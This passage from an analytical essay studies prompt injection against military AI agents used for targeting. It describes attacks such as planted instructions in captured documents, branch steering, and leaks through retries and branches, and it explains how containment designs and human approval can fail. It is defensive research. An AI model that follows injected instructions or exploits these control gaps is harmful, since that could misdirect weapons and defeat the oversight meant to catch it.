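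The number of checks matters less than whether they depend on the same information. If three independent checks each catch a false target 90% of the time, the chance that it gets past all three is 0.1³, or 0.1%. If all three use the same database, one wrong entry can make them all fail, and the chance could be as high as 10%.

### Bad inputs without an attacker

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American air-defence system Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft. Patriot tracks objects by radar, classifies them, and can fire with or without an operator's command. On 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members, after the software classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The British board of inquiry found that the classification rules were too broad for the threat in Iraq and that the Tornado's identification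 transponder was probably not working. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had not concentrated on recognising false alarms. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system again mistook an aircraft for a missile.

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later compared these losses with the size of the air campaign. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles. With that many sorties, a system that wrongly attacked one friendly sortie in 10,000 would do so about four times. An adversary could therefore cause more friendly fire by slightly raising the system's error rate, without having to control the system.

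Friendly fire has continued with newer equipment. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 that belonged to the carrier it was escorting. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that Navy investigators blamed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

During the Iran war, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait on the night of 1 March 2026, US Eastern time. All six crew members survived. The first official account, CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. The Wall Street Journal later blamed a single Kuwaiti fighter pilot who fired three missiles, according to a summary by Antena 3, *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur*. Iranian drones were attacking Kuwait at the time, and the Kuwaitis declared the F-15s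 hostile when the jets appeared on radar. No published finding indicates that AI played a part or that Iran supplied false data.

The worst known mistake of the war came on its first day, 28 February, when American missiles hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab. The strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon does not appear to have published its report, so accounts of what went wrong rely mainly on unnamed officials.

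The school stood on land that was once part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and the American targeting database still listed it as a military site. Satellite images had shown new walls and entrances by about 2017, and children's play areas a year later. An analyst noted some of the changes in 2019, but in a system separate from the targeting database, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. The targeting systems themselves flagged some Iranian records as outdated, but to save time, senior commanders still approved some of the strikes based on those records, according to a CNN report cited in Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

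Targeting was rushed because American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Maven had cut hours of preparation to minutes, and no specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed the Minab site, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation.

Accounts of AI's role differ. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the strike and that human error probably had. Albergotti's sources also blamed people, and he argued that AI would have been less likely to make the mistake, since an internet search could have found the school. Bloomberg's sources later said that over-reliance on AI had contributed, because some staff expected Maven to detect outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that there was no evidence its software was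 at fault. These accounts are compatible if people made the original error and others then trusted the software to find it.

The sources disagree more directly about the language model's role. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets. The published findings do not establish that a language model selected the school.

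None of these accounts mentions planted material, but they suggest what an enemy could achieve by corrupting a single record, because so many later steps relied on the same entry. A hijacked agent with authority to update the database could also mark an old record as recently reviewed, which might remove the warning that commanders had a chance to see.

Zee News reports that Palantir has since added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and looks for reasons to disqualify it. This should help against honest mistakes such as the one at Minab. But if a language model does the rechecking, an enemy could try to protect an ammunition depot by planting text that describes it as a school. Albergotti's internet search would have a similar weakness, because the enemy can also publish web pages.

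### What an instruction adds to decoys and jamming

A sceptic could accept all this and still see little reason for an enemy to use prompt injection. Armies already use smoke against laser-guided bombs and jammers against radar and satellite navigation, and Kwik himself regards attacks on AI as a new version of such countermeasures. An inflatable decoy gun can fool human observers as well as software, and it still works when the deployer changes its model. Jamming takes effect at once and the side using it can often see the result, whereas a planted page may go unread for weeks.

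The sceptic is probably right about two of the five aims. An army can make its opponent waste shells by setting out decoys, as the Chinese Red Force did at Zhurihe, and can make a system perform badly by jamming it.

But jamming gives the adversary little control over what happens next. A bomb that loses its guidance in smoke may still hit its target, or it may land in a field or a town. A decoy draws fire only to its own location. With an injected instruction, the adversary can specify another place and a time, and tell the agent to wait for a particular event, such as the first report of a river crossing. A trigger hidden through data poisoning can do much the same, but only if the adversary can access the training data.

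False content can also specify a place and a time. A forged diary can give the coordinates of a friendly bridge and say that guns will be there at dawn, but the forger has to know the coordinates. An injected instruction could tell the agent to look up the location of the deployer's own headquarters and report it as an enemy position, so the enemy would not need to know where the headquarters is. This would work only on an agent that can read both captured papers and friendly positions, and a simple comparison of the proposed target with those positions should catch it. No published experiment has tested such an attack on a targeting system.

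Prompt injection therefore adds most where the enemy wants a specific result and the deployer has left out a specific check. An enemy could also combine prompt injection with a decoy, placing the decoy at the location given in the injected instruction so that a drone sent to confirm the target finds something there.

### A clash that a third party starts

Cold War strategists used the term "catalytic war" for a war between two states that a third party deliberately sets off. AI agents might give third parties a new way to try to start one. No one has documented an attempt that used prompt injection, so the following argument is about how one could happen.

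A government that wanted two rival navies patrolling the same strait to fight could fill local websites and social media with reports that one navy is preparing to attack, knowing that the other navy's agents read them. False ship tracks like those near Crimea could support the story. If the navy receiving these reports sends ships to investigate, its rival will detect them approaching and may send more of its own. Each side would then be reacting to real ship movements, so the escalation could continue without further forgeries.

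An injected instruction could directly cause a hostile act if the agent had enough authority. It might send a naval drone across a boundary or make a network-defence agent attack a computer in a rival state. The rival would see the drone but not the injected text. The drone's owner could say that an outsider had hijacked its agent, but a government that had sent the drone on purpose could say the same. To prove the hijacking, the owner might have to show its rival the logs of a classified system.

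Past mistakes give some idea of how states respond. In 1999 the Central Intelligence Agency used outdated maps and wrongly identified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The resulting American air strike killed three Chinese citizens, according to The New York Times's report on Minab. China publicly rejected the claim that the strike was an accident, and crowds attacked the American embassy in Beijing, but China did not retaliate with force. After the loss of the three F-15s, CENTCOM thanked Kuwait's forces for their help. Kuwait was a partner and the crews had survived, so there was little reason to suspect a deliberate attack. A third party trying to provoke a conflict through such a mistake would be more likely to succeed between two states that already suspect each other of hostile intent.

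Leaders may also assign blame before the facts are known. A week after the Minab strike, President Trump said Iran had carried it out. The weapon was a Tomahawk, which only the United States was using in that war, and the preliminary military inquiry found the United States responsible.

Several things would slow the chain. A forged report has to match what a state learns from its own satellites and patrols, which the third party doesn't control. Officials can telephone the other government, and leaders have strong reasons not to start a war over one drone. One person's judgement can also stop it. In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to begin with many more.

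Petrov had minutes to think, and his job was to report an attack, not to launch missiles. The danger grows if agents on both sides can respond to each other before a person has checked what is happening. The Lieber Institute article gives an extreme case in which an adversary slips intruder drones into a decentralised swarm and sends the other drones false messages. Neither side may be able to predict what the swarm will do. That uncertainty might deter a third party that wants a limited clash, but not one that would welcome a large one.

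## Whether system design can contain a hijacked agent

A hijacked agent can misdirect a drone or start a clash only if another system carries out its requests. Engineers can use fixed rules to control which requests that system carries out. Armies have worked on such rules since the 1970s, when people with different clearances began to share the same computers.

### Secrecy and integrity

In 1973 David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation wrote the best-known secrecy rules, for the US Air Force. Under these rules, a program may not read data above its clearance, and a program that handles secret data may not write to anywhere less secret. The second rule guards against hidden malicious code, which even a cleared user may run by mistake.

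A few years later Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, reversed the rules to protect integrity, meaning how far data can be trusted. In his version, a trusted program may not read untrusted data, and an untrusted program may not change trusted data.

An injected instruction on a captured page breaks no secrecy rule when it enters a secret network, because Bell and LaPadula's rules let data move up to a higher classification level. If the page then triggers a drone flight, untrusted text has controlled a trusted action. That hijacking is an integrity failure, though a leak may follow. Classification markings don't help because they restrict who may read a page without identifying who wrote it.

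Biba's strict rule would stop the agent from reading captured papers. His softer rule lets a program read anything, but the program becomes only as trusted as the least trustworthy thing it has read. Under that rule, an agent that had read the papers could still write a summary but could no longer request a flight. Almost 50 years later, David C recommended nearly the same rule when he advised lowering a model's privileges to the level of whoever wrote its input.

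### Fewer tools, and a planner that doesn't read

The simplest precaution is to give an agent only the tools its task needs, which computer scientists call least authority. A defence called Tool Filter has the model choose those tools at the start of the task and removes the rest. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) tested it on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks with malicious instructions planted in the data. They counted 152 successful attacks on an unprotected agent and 20 on one with the filter. But the officer has asked her agent to look at anything urgent, so it has to keep its drone tool.

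In 2023 Simon Willison proposed splitting the agent into two models. The planner reads the officer's request and can call tools, but it never reads untrusted text. The reader processes the captured pages and has no tools. Ordinary code stores the reader's answers under names such as "summary 1", and the planner can have summary 1 shown to the officer without reading it. An order hidden in a page reaches only the reader, which cannot send a drone.

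How much this split achieves depends on what the user asked for. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) sorts the 144 combinations of task and attack in AgentDojo's banking section. In 97, the attack needs an action the plan would never include, such as a payment when the user wanted only a summary of recent transactions. In the other 47, the plan already contains an action the attacker can use. The officer's request is of the second kind because it already includes a flight.

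### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL in 2025 to protect the data that passes through a plan as well as the plan itself. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues explain in *CaMeLoT* (2026), a follow-up with two authors from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, it works in four steps:

1. The planner turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python, before any model reads untrusted data.
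2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. When a line needs something from a document, the interpreter asks the reader for it.
3. The interpreter tags each value with where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code inspects the tags and allows or refuses the call.

Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a program that reads a chat channel, has the reader find Bob's email address, and sends Bob a message. An attacker who writes in the channel can't add a step to the program, but he can make the reader return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. A policy that accepts only recipients from a trusted source stops the message, because the address is tagged as coming from the channel.

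The guarantee holds only if the user's request can be trusted. Tallam and Miller (2025) point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that the design treats the user's words as safe. If an officer pasted a paragraph from a captured page into her request, the enemy's text would go straight into the planner.

### Labels on every value

Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a related system called FIDES. It gives every piece of data an integrity label and a secrecy label. When the agent combines two pieces, the result takes the more restrictive label of each kind:

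(trusted, secret) ⊔ (untrusted, public) = (untrusted, secret)

The symbol ⊔ stands for this combination. Secrecy labels can also list the people allowed to read something. If A, B and C may read one report and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both.

The system then relies mainly on two policies. The agent may take a consequential action only if the decision and its details are trusted, and it may send information only to people allowed to read it. A developer can relax the first policy for particular details, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing an untrusted message.

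The planner in FIDES works one step at a time, so it doesn't have to write the whole program in advance. It sees trusted results directly and gets placeholders for untrusted ones. It can open a placeholder, but everything it decides afterwards counts as untrusted. It can also ask the reader model a question and restrict the answer to a fixed type, such as yes or no. The answer's label records the type, so a policy can let a yes-or-no answer influence an action because it carries only one bit.

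Costa and colleagues prove that such a system can prevent secret data from flowing directly into a place an adversary can see. The proof doesn't cover what an adversary can infer from which actions the agent takes. They argue that a stronger guarantee would in practice forbid the agent from doing anything visible after reading a secret. These labels therefore wouldn't protect the three bits that an enemy could read from a drone's route.

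### What the tests found

FIDES allowed no successful attacks on AgentDojo when its policies were on. Without them it allowed 21, about as many as Tool Filter, because the planner could then open placeholders and continue.

The perfect score is partly due to how Costa and colleagues assigned the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, which required knowing in advance where the attacks would come from. In one task, the agent had to change a password if it saw a suspicious payment. It acted on the amount, which was labelled trusted, although the payer chooses the amount in real life. A military unit can label a whole box of captured papers untrusted, but labelling a database that mixes the unit's own reports with quotations from the enemy is much harder.

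Protection also reduces the number of tasks agents complete. The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o agents completed when not under attack. The last column gives the share of tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent reads.

| Setting | No protection | Policies on an ordinary agent | FIDES with policies | Next step depends on data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% | 5% |
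| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% | 10% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% | 44% |
| Slack messages | 93% | 20% | 48% | 43% |

Some of the losses came from GPT-4o misusing the placeholders, and switching to o1, a stronger model, raised the travel figure from 41% to 68%. Other losses were unavoidable because many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policies exist to prevent.

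CaMeL similarly reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. Tallam and Miller put its completion rate on AgentDojo at 67%. When Garby and colleagues reran it on the banking tasks with two newer models, it completed 67% and 71% of the tasks without its policies and 37.5% with them. There are only 16 banking tasks, so each rate from the rerun could be off by 20 points or more.

Without its policies, CaMeL still resisted 617 of the 622 attacks that ran to completion. Separating the planner from the reader therefore provided nearly all the protection, and adding the policies stopped the last five attacks but halved the agent's usefulness. The comparison overstates how well separation protects the agent, because AgentDojo uses a fixed set of attacks. An enemy who knew the design would try to supply a false value instead of giving the agent orders.

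In at least one of the five, the planner undid its own protection. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program with a branch for each available tool and let the file's contents determine which branch ran. This gave the file's author back the control that the design had removed.

### Breaks and successors in 2026

Garby and colleagues also found errors in how CaMeL tracks its tags. If a program inserted an untrusted value into a sentence, the sentence counted as trusted. In a military version, a grid reference from a captured page would lose its warning tag as soon as the program wrote "fly to" in front of it. Another flaw lets a secret leak through a branch of the program that doesn't run. CaMeL also doesn't track the code that retries failed programs, so an attacker could extract a secret one bit per retry.

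LLMbda is a small programming language with label rules and a machine-checked proof that those rules are sound. An agent written in it completed 65% to 75% of the banking tasks, depending on the model, and resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. It completes more tasks than CaMeL partly because the planner may declare in advance that it will trust a particular untrusted value. Both failures came from that permission. The user had asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, but the attacker had replaced the bill, so the agent made the requested payment with details the attacker chose. Withdrawing the permission blocked the attack but made three of the 16 tasks impossible.

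*CaMeLoT* adds a check on the whole program before it runs. It compares every path the program could take with rules about order, such as a rule that nobody may disconnect a computer before the incident team approves. In a simulated security centre, this caught all seven unsafe programs that Nikolaou and colleagues had written. A simplified version of CaMeL caught one, though they had chosen rules that CaMeL can't express. An army could use the same method to require that an agent check against friendly positions before every drone request.

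Agents that work through a screen are harder to protect, because a planner that can't see the screen has to write a program that covers everything it might show. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found that these programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for the AgentDojo benchmark. They tested their protected agent on 109 tasks that an unprotected Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent had completed. It completed 28% of them on a single attempt and 57% when allowed five attempts.

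The researchers also describe an attack they call branch steering. Many websites show a cookie notice, so the planner includes a branch for clicking it away. When the researchers put a fake notice inside an advertisement, the reader reported a cookie notice and the agent clicked through to the attacker's site. Every step was in the approved program. Comparing the picture of the page with its underlying code stopped only some of the fake notices. A ground robot with a branch for "if the road is closed, turn right" would be open to the same attack.

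Chains of agents create another gap. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes several agents that each use CaMeL. Two of them receive the injected text as tool output, so their planners never see it. But an email agent's planner reads the instruction directly and sends private information to the attacker. The same could happen in the targeting chain if one agent's report became the next agent's request. To prevent this, the label would have to stay attached to the text through every database and across every network.

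### Diodes, gateways and interlocks

Armies also enforce separation with hardware. A data diode is a link that carries data in only one direction, typically an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a sensor at the other. Armies use diodes to bring reports into a secret network without letting anything out, which physically enforces Bell and LaPadula's rule. This setup does not stop injection, because the enemy's text travels in the permitted direction.

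Protecting a system's integrity requires a data diode that only lets data out. Some power stations install one so that engineers elsewhere can monitor the equipment but nobody outside can send it commands. A gun with only an outgoing link would likewise be safe from a hijacked agent's commands, but it also couldn't receive target data from the agent. A soldier would have to type in the coordinates, and he would enter false ones from the agent if he didn't know they were false.

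A cross-domain solution can protect integrity as well as secrecy if it accepts only fixed formats. The gateway between the intelligence network and the drone team might pass only a grid reference, a time and one of five request codes. As with Link 16 messages, this format would keep out injected instructions but not false values.

Gateways often rebuild files as well, copying the visible text and pictures into a new file and leaving behind any scripts, hidden layers and file properties. This works well against malicious software and hidden text. It won't remove an instruction printed in ordinary type deep in a long document, because that instruction is part of the visible content. Rebuilding can also discard evidence, so a unit would need to keep the original file on a machine without an agent.

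Interlocks are the safeguards closest to the weapon. Many naval guns have a cut-out that prevents them from firing while the barrel points at their own ship, and many combat aircraft have a switch on the landing gear that blocks weapon release on the ground. These devices don't process text, so injected instructions cannot affect them. A drone could have a similar limit, such as a boundary that a separate computer loads before take-off. But an interlock prevents only the accidents its designers foresaw, and one that relies on a database gives no protection if the agent can edit the database.

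Even with this equipment, an air gap does not keep out captured material. In 2008 someone plugged an infected flash drive into a US military laptop in the Middle East, which put a malicious program onto classified networks. The Pentagon could treat that as a mistake and restrict the use of such drives. An intelligence unit can't do the same, because carrying enemy documents and drives across the gap is its job.

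### The captured papers with labels

Suppose the unit gives its agent a separate planner and reader, with a label on each item:

| Item | Who can write it | Integrity | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer's request | The officer | Trusted | Secret |
| The captured pages | The enemy | Untrusted | Secret |
| The reader's summary | The enemy, indirectly | Untrusted | Secret |
| A grid reference from a page | The enemy | Untrusted | Secret |
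| The map of friendly positions | The unit | Trusted | Secret |

The pages are secret because the unit doesn't want the enemy to know it has them. The planner turns the officer's request into a program that has the reader summarise the pages and list any urgent sites, each with a type and a grid reference. The program then requests a flight over the most urgent site and shows the officer the summary. The unit's policy requires the decision to fly to come from a trusted source. It allows the grid reference to come from a page if the reference has eight digits, lies within the unit's area and isn't close to friendly troops.

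One page contains an injected instruction to request a flight over the empty valley. The reader has no drone tool, and the program has no step for carrying out instructions found in pages, so the instruction doesn't trigger a flight request. At most, it appears in the summary as a strange sentence.

Another page is the forged diary, which places an artillery battery in the valley. Every component then works as designed. The reader lists the battery with its grid reference, the reference passes all three checks, and the drone takes off.

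A cleverer injected instruction, to report an urgent battery in the valley, produces the same flight because the reader fills in the form as instructed. The design has in effect converted the instruction into false content. This limits the enemy considerably, since he can no longer choose the action, open other files or send anything out. But he can still achieve his aim of choosing where the drone goes.

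A stricter policy would refuse any grid reference from an untrusted page. The drone could then never look at a place because the captured papers mention it, and the officer's request would be impossible. A compromise is to limit how much the enemy can choose. Eight digits can name 100 million points, or

log₂ 10⁸ ≈ 26.6 bits

If the officer first marks 16 areas on a map and the reader may only pick one, the enemy's influence falls to four bits, but the enemy can still send the drone to whichever of the 16 suits him best. Small answers also add up, because the answers to 27 yes-or-no questions about the pages would be enough to specify any of the 100 million points.

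Labels can show that a value came from the enemy, but not whether it is true. The network experiment by Shayoni and colleagues avoided this problem because its gate checked each change against the organisation's own approval records. An army can likewise check friendly positions, approvals and no-strike lists against records the enemy doesn't write. It has no such record of where the enemy's guns are, so it reads the enemy's documents to find out.

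### Agents that have to act on what they read

If a captured page reveals that a bridge will be blown up at noon, a program written before the captured documents were read may have no step for acting on the warning. Critics of containment can argue that an agent that isn't allowed to change course after reading is hardly an agent, and that armies will switch the protection off once it gets in the way. The halved completion rates on the banking tasks suggest that armies would be tempted to do so.

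Defenders reply that designers can list most useful reactions in advance. Costa and colleagues give the example of an assistant that looks for meeting requests in untrusted emails. The reader first answers yes or no, and if the answer is yes, the planner has it extract the date and names for the calendar. A military planner could offer the reader four choices for each page: file it, translate it in full, show it to the officer at once, or propose a flight. The page about the bridge would go to the officer, and the enemy would only be able to interrupt her.

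This reply is persuasive for sorting and summarising, where a wrong choice wastes a few minutes. The published results support it less than they might seem to, because Costa and colleagues left fixed-type answers out of their AgentDojo tests. It is also less persuasive when the items on the list are more dangerous, since a single bit is enough to decide whether a battery fires.

Better planning models should recover some of the lost work. In Foerster and colleagues' tests, the choice of planning model mattered more than the choice of model that operated the screen, and the planning models they tested are all older ones now. No planning model can recover tasks that require following instructions in an untrusted document. For those tasks, the unit must either trust a value the enemy may have supplied or check it some other way.

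### Counting what the enemy would control

The dispute depends largely on how often soldiers' requests resemble the bill-paying task. An army could measure this without staging any attacks by collecting a month of real requests to its agents, having a planner turn each one into a program, and counting the programs in which a value written by the enemy decides the target, time or recipient of a consequential action. In the banking test, the plan already contained what the attacker needed in 47 of 144 combinations (about a third), but nobody has published the equivalent figure for an intelligence unit.

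A red team that knows the design should then attack the programs by planting both instructions and false content. Testers should separately record any action that wasn't in the program and any permitted action that had the result the red team wanted. Actions outside the program should never happen, so even one would reveal a fault in the tracking, but a run with none doesn't prove that there are no faults.

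The testers would also run the same requests through an unprotected agent with nothing planted, to measure how much less work the agent completes with the protection. If the enemy could decide a consequential detail in only a few requests, the army could contain the agent and have people handle those few. If he could do so in most of them, containment would still prevent leaks and unplanned actions, but the safety of each flight or strike would depend on someone noticing a false grid reference.

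## Whether an operator can catch an injected action in time

Suppose the request for a flight over the empty valley passes every technical check and appears on the officer's screen, where she can approve or refuse it. Operator confirmation requires a person to approve an agent's proposed action before it takes effect. It is the most direct way to provide the human judgment that Directive 3000.09 requires for weapons. It may also be the last safeguard, because software can't verify that a grid reference is true.

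### What the officer needs

Confirmation is useful only if the officer has a real chance of spotting a bad request and refusing it. She needs time to check the request, information the agent didn't write, the skill to judge what she finds, and the freedom to refuse without her commander blaming her for the delay.

An injected instruction can corrupt the information an operator uses to judge an agent's request. For example, her screen might show a grid reference and a sentence explaining that captured papers place an artillery battery there. The agent wrote that sentence after reading the enemy's papers, so the enemy may have shaped both the request and the reason for it. Extra time won't help if she spends it rereading the same summary. Knowledge of artillery won't help much either, since a battery could plausibly be there.

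If ordinary code copies the action, place and time directly from the tool call to the operator's screen, a hijacked agent can't show the operator one flight and request another. But the code can't verify the agent's reason for the action. To check that, the operator needs a source the agent hasn't rewritten, such as the scanned page or a patrol's report.

Such sources may be harder to find on a modern system. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how Maven put 179 data sources on one map in 2024. Analysts had previously used several disconnected systems, sometimes reading printouts from terminals in different places. That was slow, but they saw some of the evidence before software summarised it. A language model's summary of an enemy document could now appear beside satellite and radar data, and it is unclear from public accounts whether the screen would distinguish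 the summary from the sensor data.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Automation bias is relying on software more than its accuracy justifies. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested for it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

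People who knew the least about AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with some background in AI and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI therefore seems to make people more likely to follow its advice, which is a concern for an army that is giving chatbots to more than a million staff.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%. Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice only, the rates estimated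 with a statistical model were 8.3% and 18.2%.

The study also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, but these figures are probably too high. The count is supposed to include only rounds in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer. For cadets it is 516, which is nearly all of the about 524 easy rounds in which they should have received AI advice. Many of the supposed rejections may therefore have come from cadets who already had the right answer and had no reason to change it.

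The result for wrong advice is encouraging, but the officer's task is harder in two ways. The cadets could see the aircraft, and the adviser could not control what they saw. They also committed to an answer before they heard the advice, whereas the officer first learns of the valley from the agent's proposal.

Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Trusting a well-tested adviser more is generally sensible, but it means an enemy gains most by hijacking an agent that has earned its users' trust. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review of earlier experiments, which found that people make more of these errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varies.

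### Approving requests all day

Programmers who use AI agents already confirm the agents' actions. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, traditionally asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent showed them, which suggests that people look harder when they review a whole task instead of each small step.

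A better test of attention is to plant a bad request and see who notices. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was an ordinary coding study, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, the automatic check that Anthropic also used in its browser tests, blocked 89% of the same commands.

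Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, and the testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects. An officer approving a strike has far more reason to check each proposal carefully. But the commands in the test were obviously dangerous, whereas an injected instruction to fly over a valley would look routine. Her attention may also fade over a shift, as the testers' did, even though later proposals are no less likely than earlier ones to come from a planted page.

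### The pace of the Iran campaign

Official figures for the American campaign against Iran give some idea of how many proposals a wartime staff might face. Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress that AI-enabled systems had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets and cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds" (*Written Statement for the Record*, 2026). He also reported that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region fell from weeks to hours, so the "seconds" figure can't cover the whole process.

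Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, also said that AI could do in seconds what had taken hours or days. He added that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. Neither man said how long a person spent on each approval.

The table turns the published totals into averages. The first-day figure comes from CSIS, and the 96-hour figure comes from a sworn declaration by Stanley, which Task & Purpose confirmed as authentic in *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. The others come from CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) and from a Pentagon briefing reported by the Washington Free Beacon.

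| Period | Targets struck | Average per day | One target every |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | over 1,000 | 1,000 | 86 seconds |
| First 96 hours | 2,000 | 500 | 2.9 minutes |
| First 29 days | over 11,000 | 379 | 3.8 minutes |
| All 38 days | over 13,000 | 342 | 4.2 minutes |

These averages don't show that anyone rushed, because several officers can work on different targets at once. Ten officers would have had about 14 minutes for each target on the first day, and an average of 42 minutes for each over the whole campaign. The number of people who approved targets isn't public. It may have been small, since CSIS reports that an Army corps using Maven in exercises needed only about 20 people to match a 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000.

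Many targets also allowed time for planning. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that more than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets emerged during the fighting and were "immediately addressed", according to LatestLY. The other 9,000 or so presumably went through slower planning. Planning a day's air sorties usually takes 72 hours, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A five-minute look at the original evidence would add about 0.1% to that. CSET suggests that AI could justify revisiting the 72-hour timeline, and a shorter one would leave less time for such checks.

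CSIS argues that Maven can speed up targeting without loss of judgment. Drew Cukor, the first director of the project behind it, recalled that staff once spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. By that account, a ten-hour job included 18 minutes of analysis. If software did the gathering, staff could double their analysis to 36 minutes and still finish the job in under an hour. But commanders can also use the saved time on more targets, and CSIS credits Maven with a tenfold increase in the number of targets US forces could strike in a day.

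The rules that commanders set can matter as much as the time an operator has to review a target. Early reports claimed that Israeli officers had only seconds to review each person whom a program called Lavender had marked as a suspected militant in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think those reports are probably wrong, and attribute the controversy to the level of confidence that commanders accepted before a strike. Extra time does little to help an officer whose orders tell her to accept weak evidence.

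### Why most refusals are mistakes

Suppose an injected instruction lies behind one proposal in 1,000. The officer stops 90% of the injected proposals, and 2% of the genuine ones because something about them looks odd. Out of 100,000 proposals, she stops 90 of the 100 injected ones and 1,998 of the 99,900 genuine ones. The share of her refusals that are correct is

90 / (90 + 1,998) ≈ 4.3%

or about one in 23.

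When an operator mistakenly refuses an action, a real battery may escape or a patrol may be left without a drone, and her colleagues will notice. They may never learn what her correct refusals prevented. Her commander will probably press her to approve more actions, and she may come to doubt her own suspicions.

Suppose the operator gives in and now stops only 0.2% of genuine proposals and half of the injected ones. One in five of her refusals is then correct, so her record looks much better, but five times as many injected proposals get through as before.

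Labels that record where information came from would help. Suppose one proposal in 50 takes its target from captured material, and all the injected proposals are in that group. Then one in 20 proposals in the group is injected. If the officer checks only that group, as accurately as before, she will have far fewer proposals to check, and about 70% of her refusals will be correct.

### When the number of proposals doubles

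An officer who receives 12 proposals an hour has five minutes for each. If she needs 90 seconds to read a proposal and record her decision, she has three and a half minutes left to check it. At 24 an hour she has two and a half minutes for each, which leaves one minute for checking. Doubling the rate therefore cuts the checking time per proposal by about 70%. At 40 an hour she has no time to check any of them.

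She could instead refuse to hurry and let the proposals queue. If she takes two minutes over each on average, she can handle 30 an hour. When arrivals and review times both vary at random, a standard formula gives the average time between a proposal's arrival and her decision:

1 / (μ − λ)

Here μ is the number she can handle per hour and λ is the number that arrive. With 12 arrivals an hour, the average delay is 1/18 of an hour, or 3.3 minutes. Doubling the arrivals to 24 triples the delay to 1/6 of an hour, or ten minutes. Once 30 arrive each hour, the queue grows without limit.

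The enemy can increase the operator's workload by leaving more papers that mention urgent targets. Most of these papers don't have to fool her, because each one that leads the agent to make a proposal leaves her less time to check the other proposals.

### Remedies and what they cost

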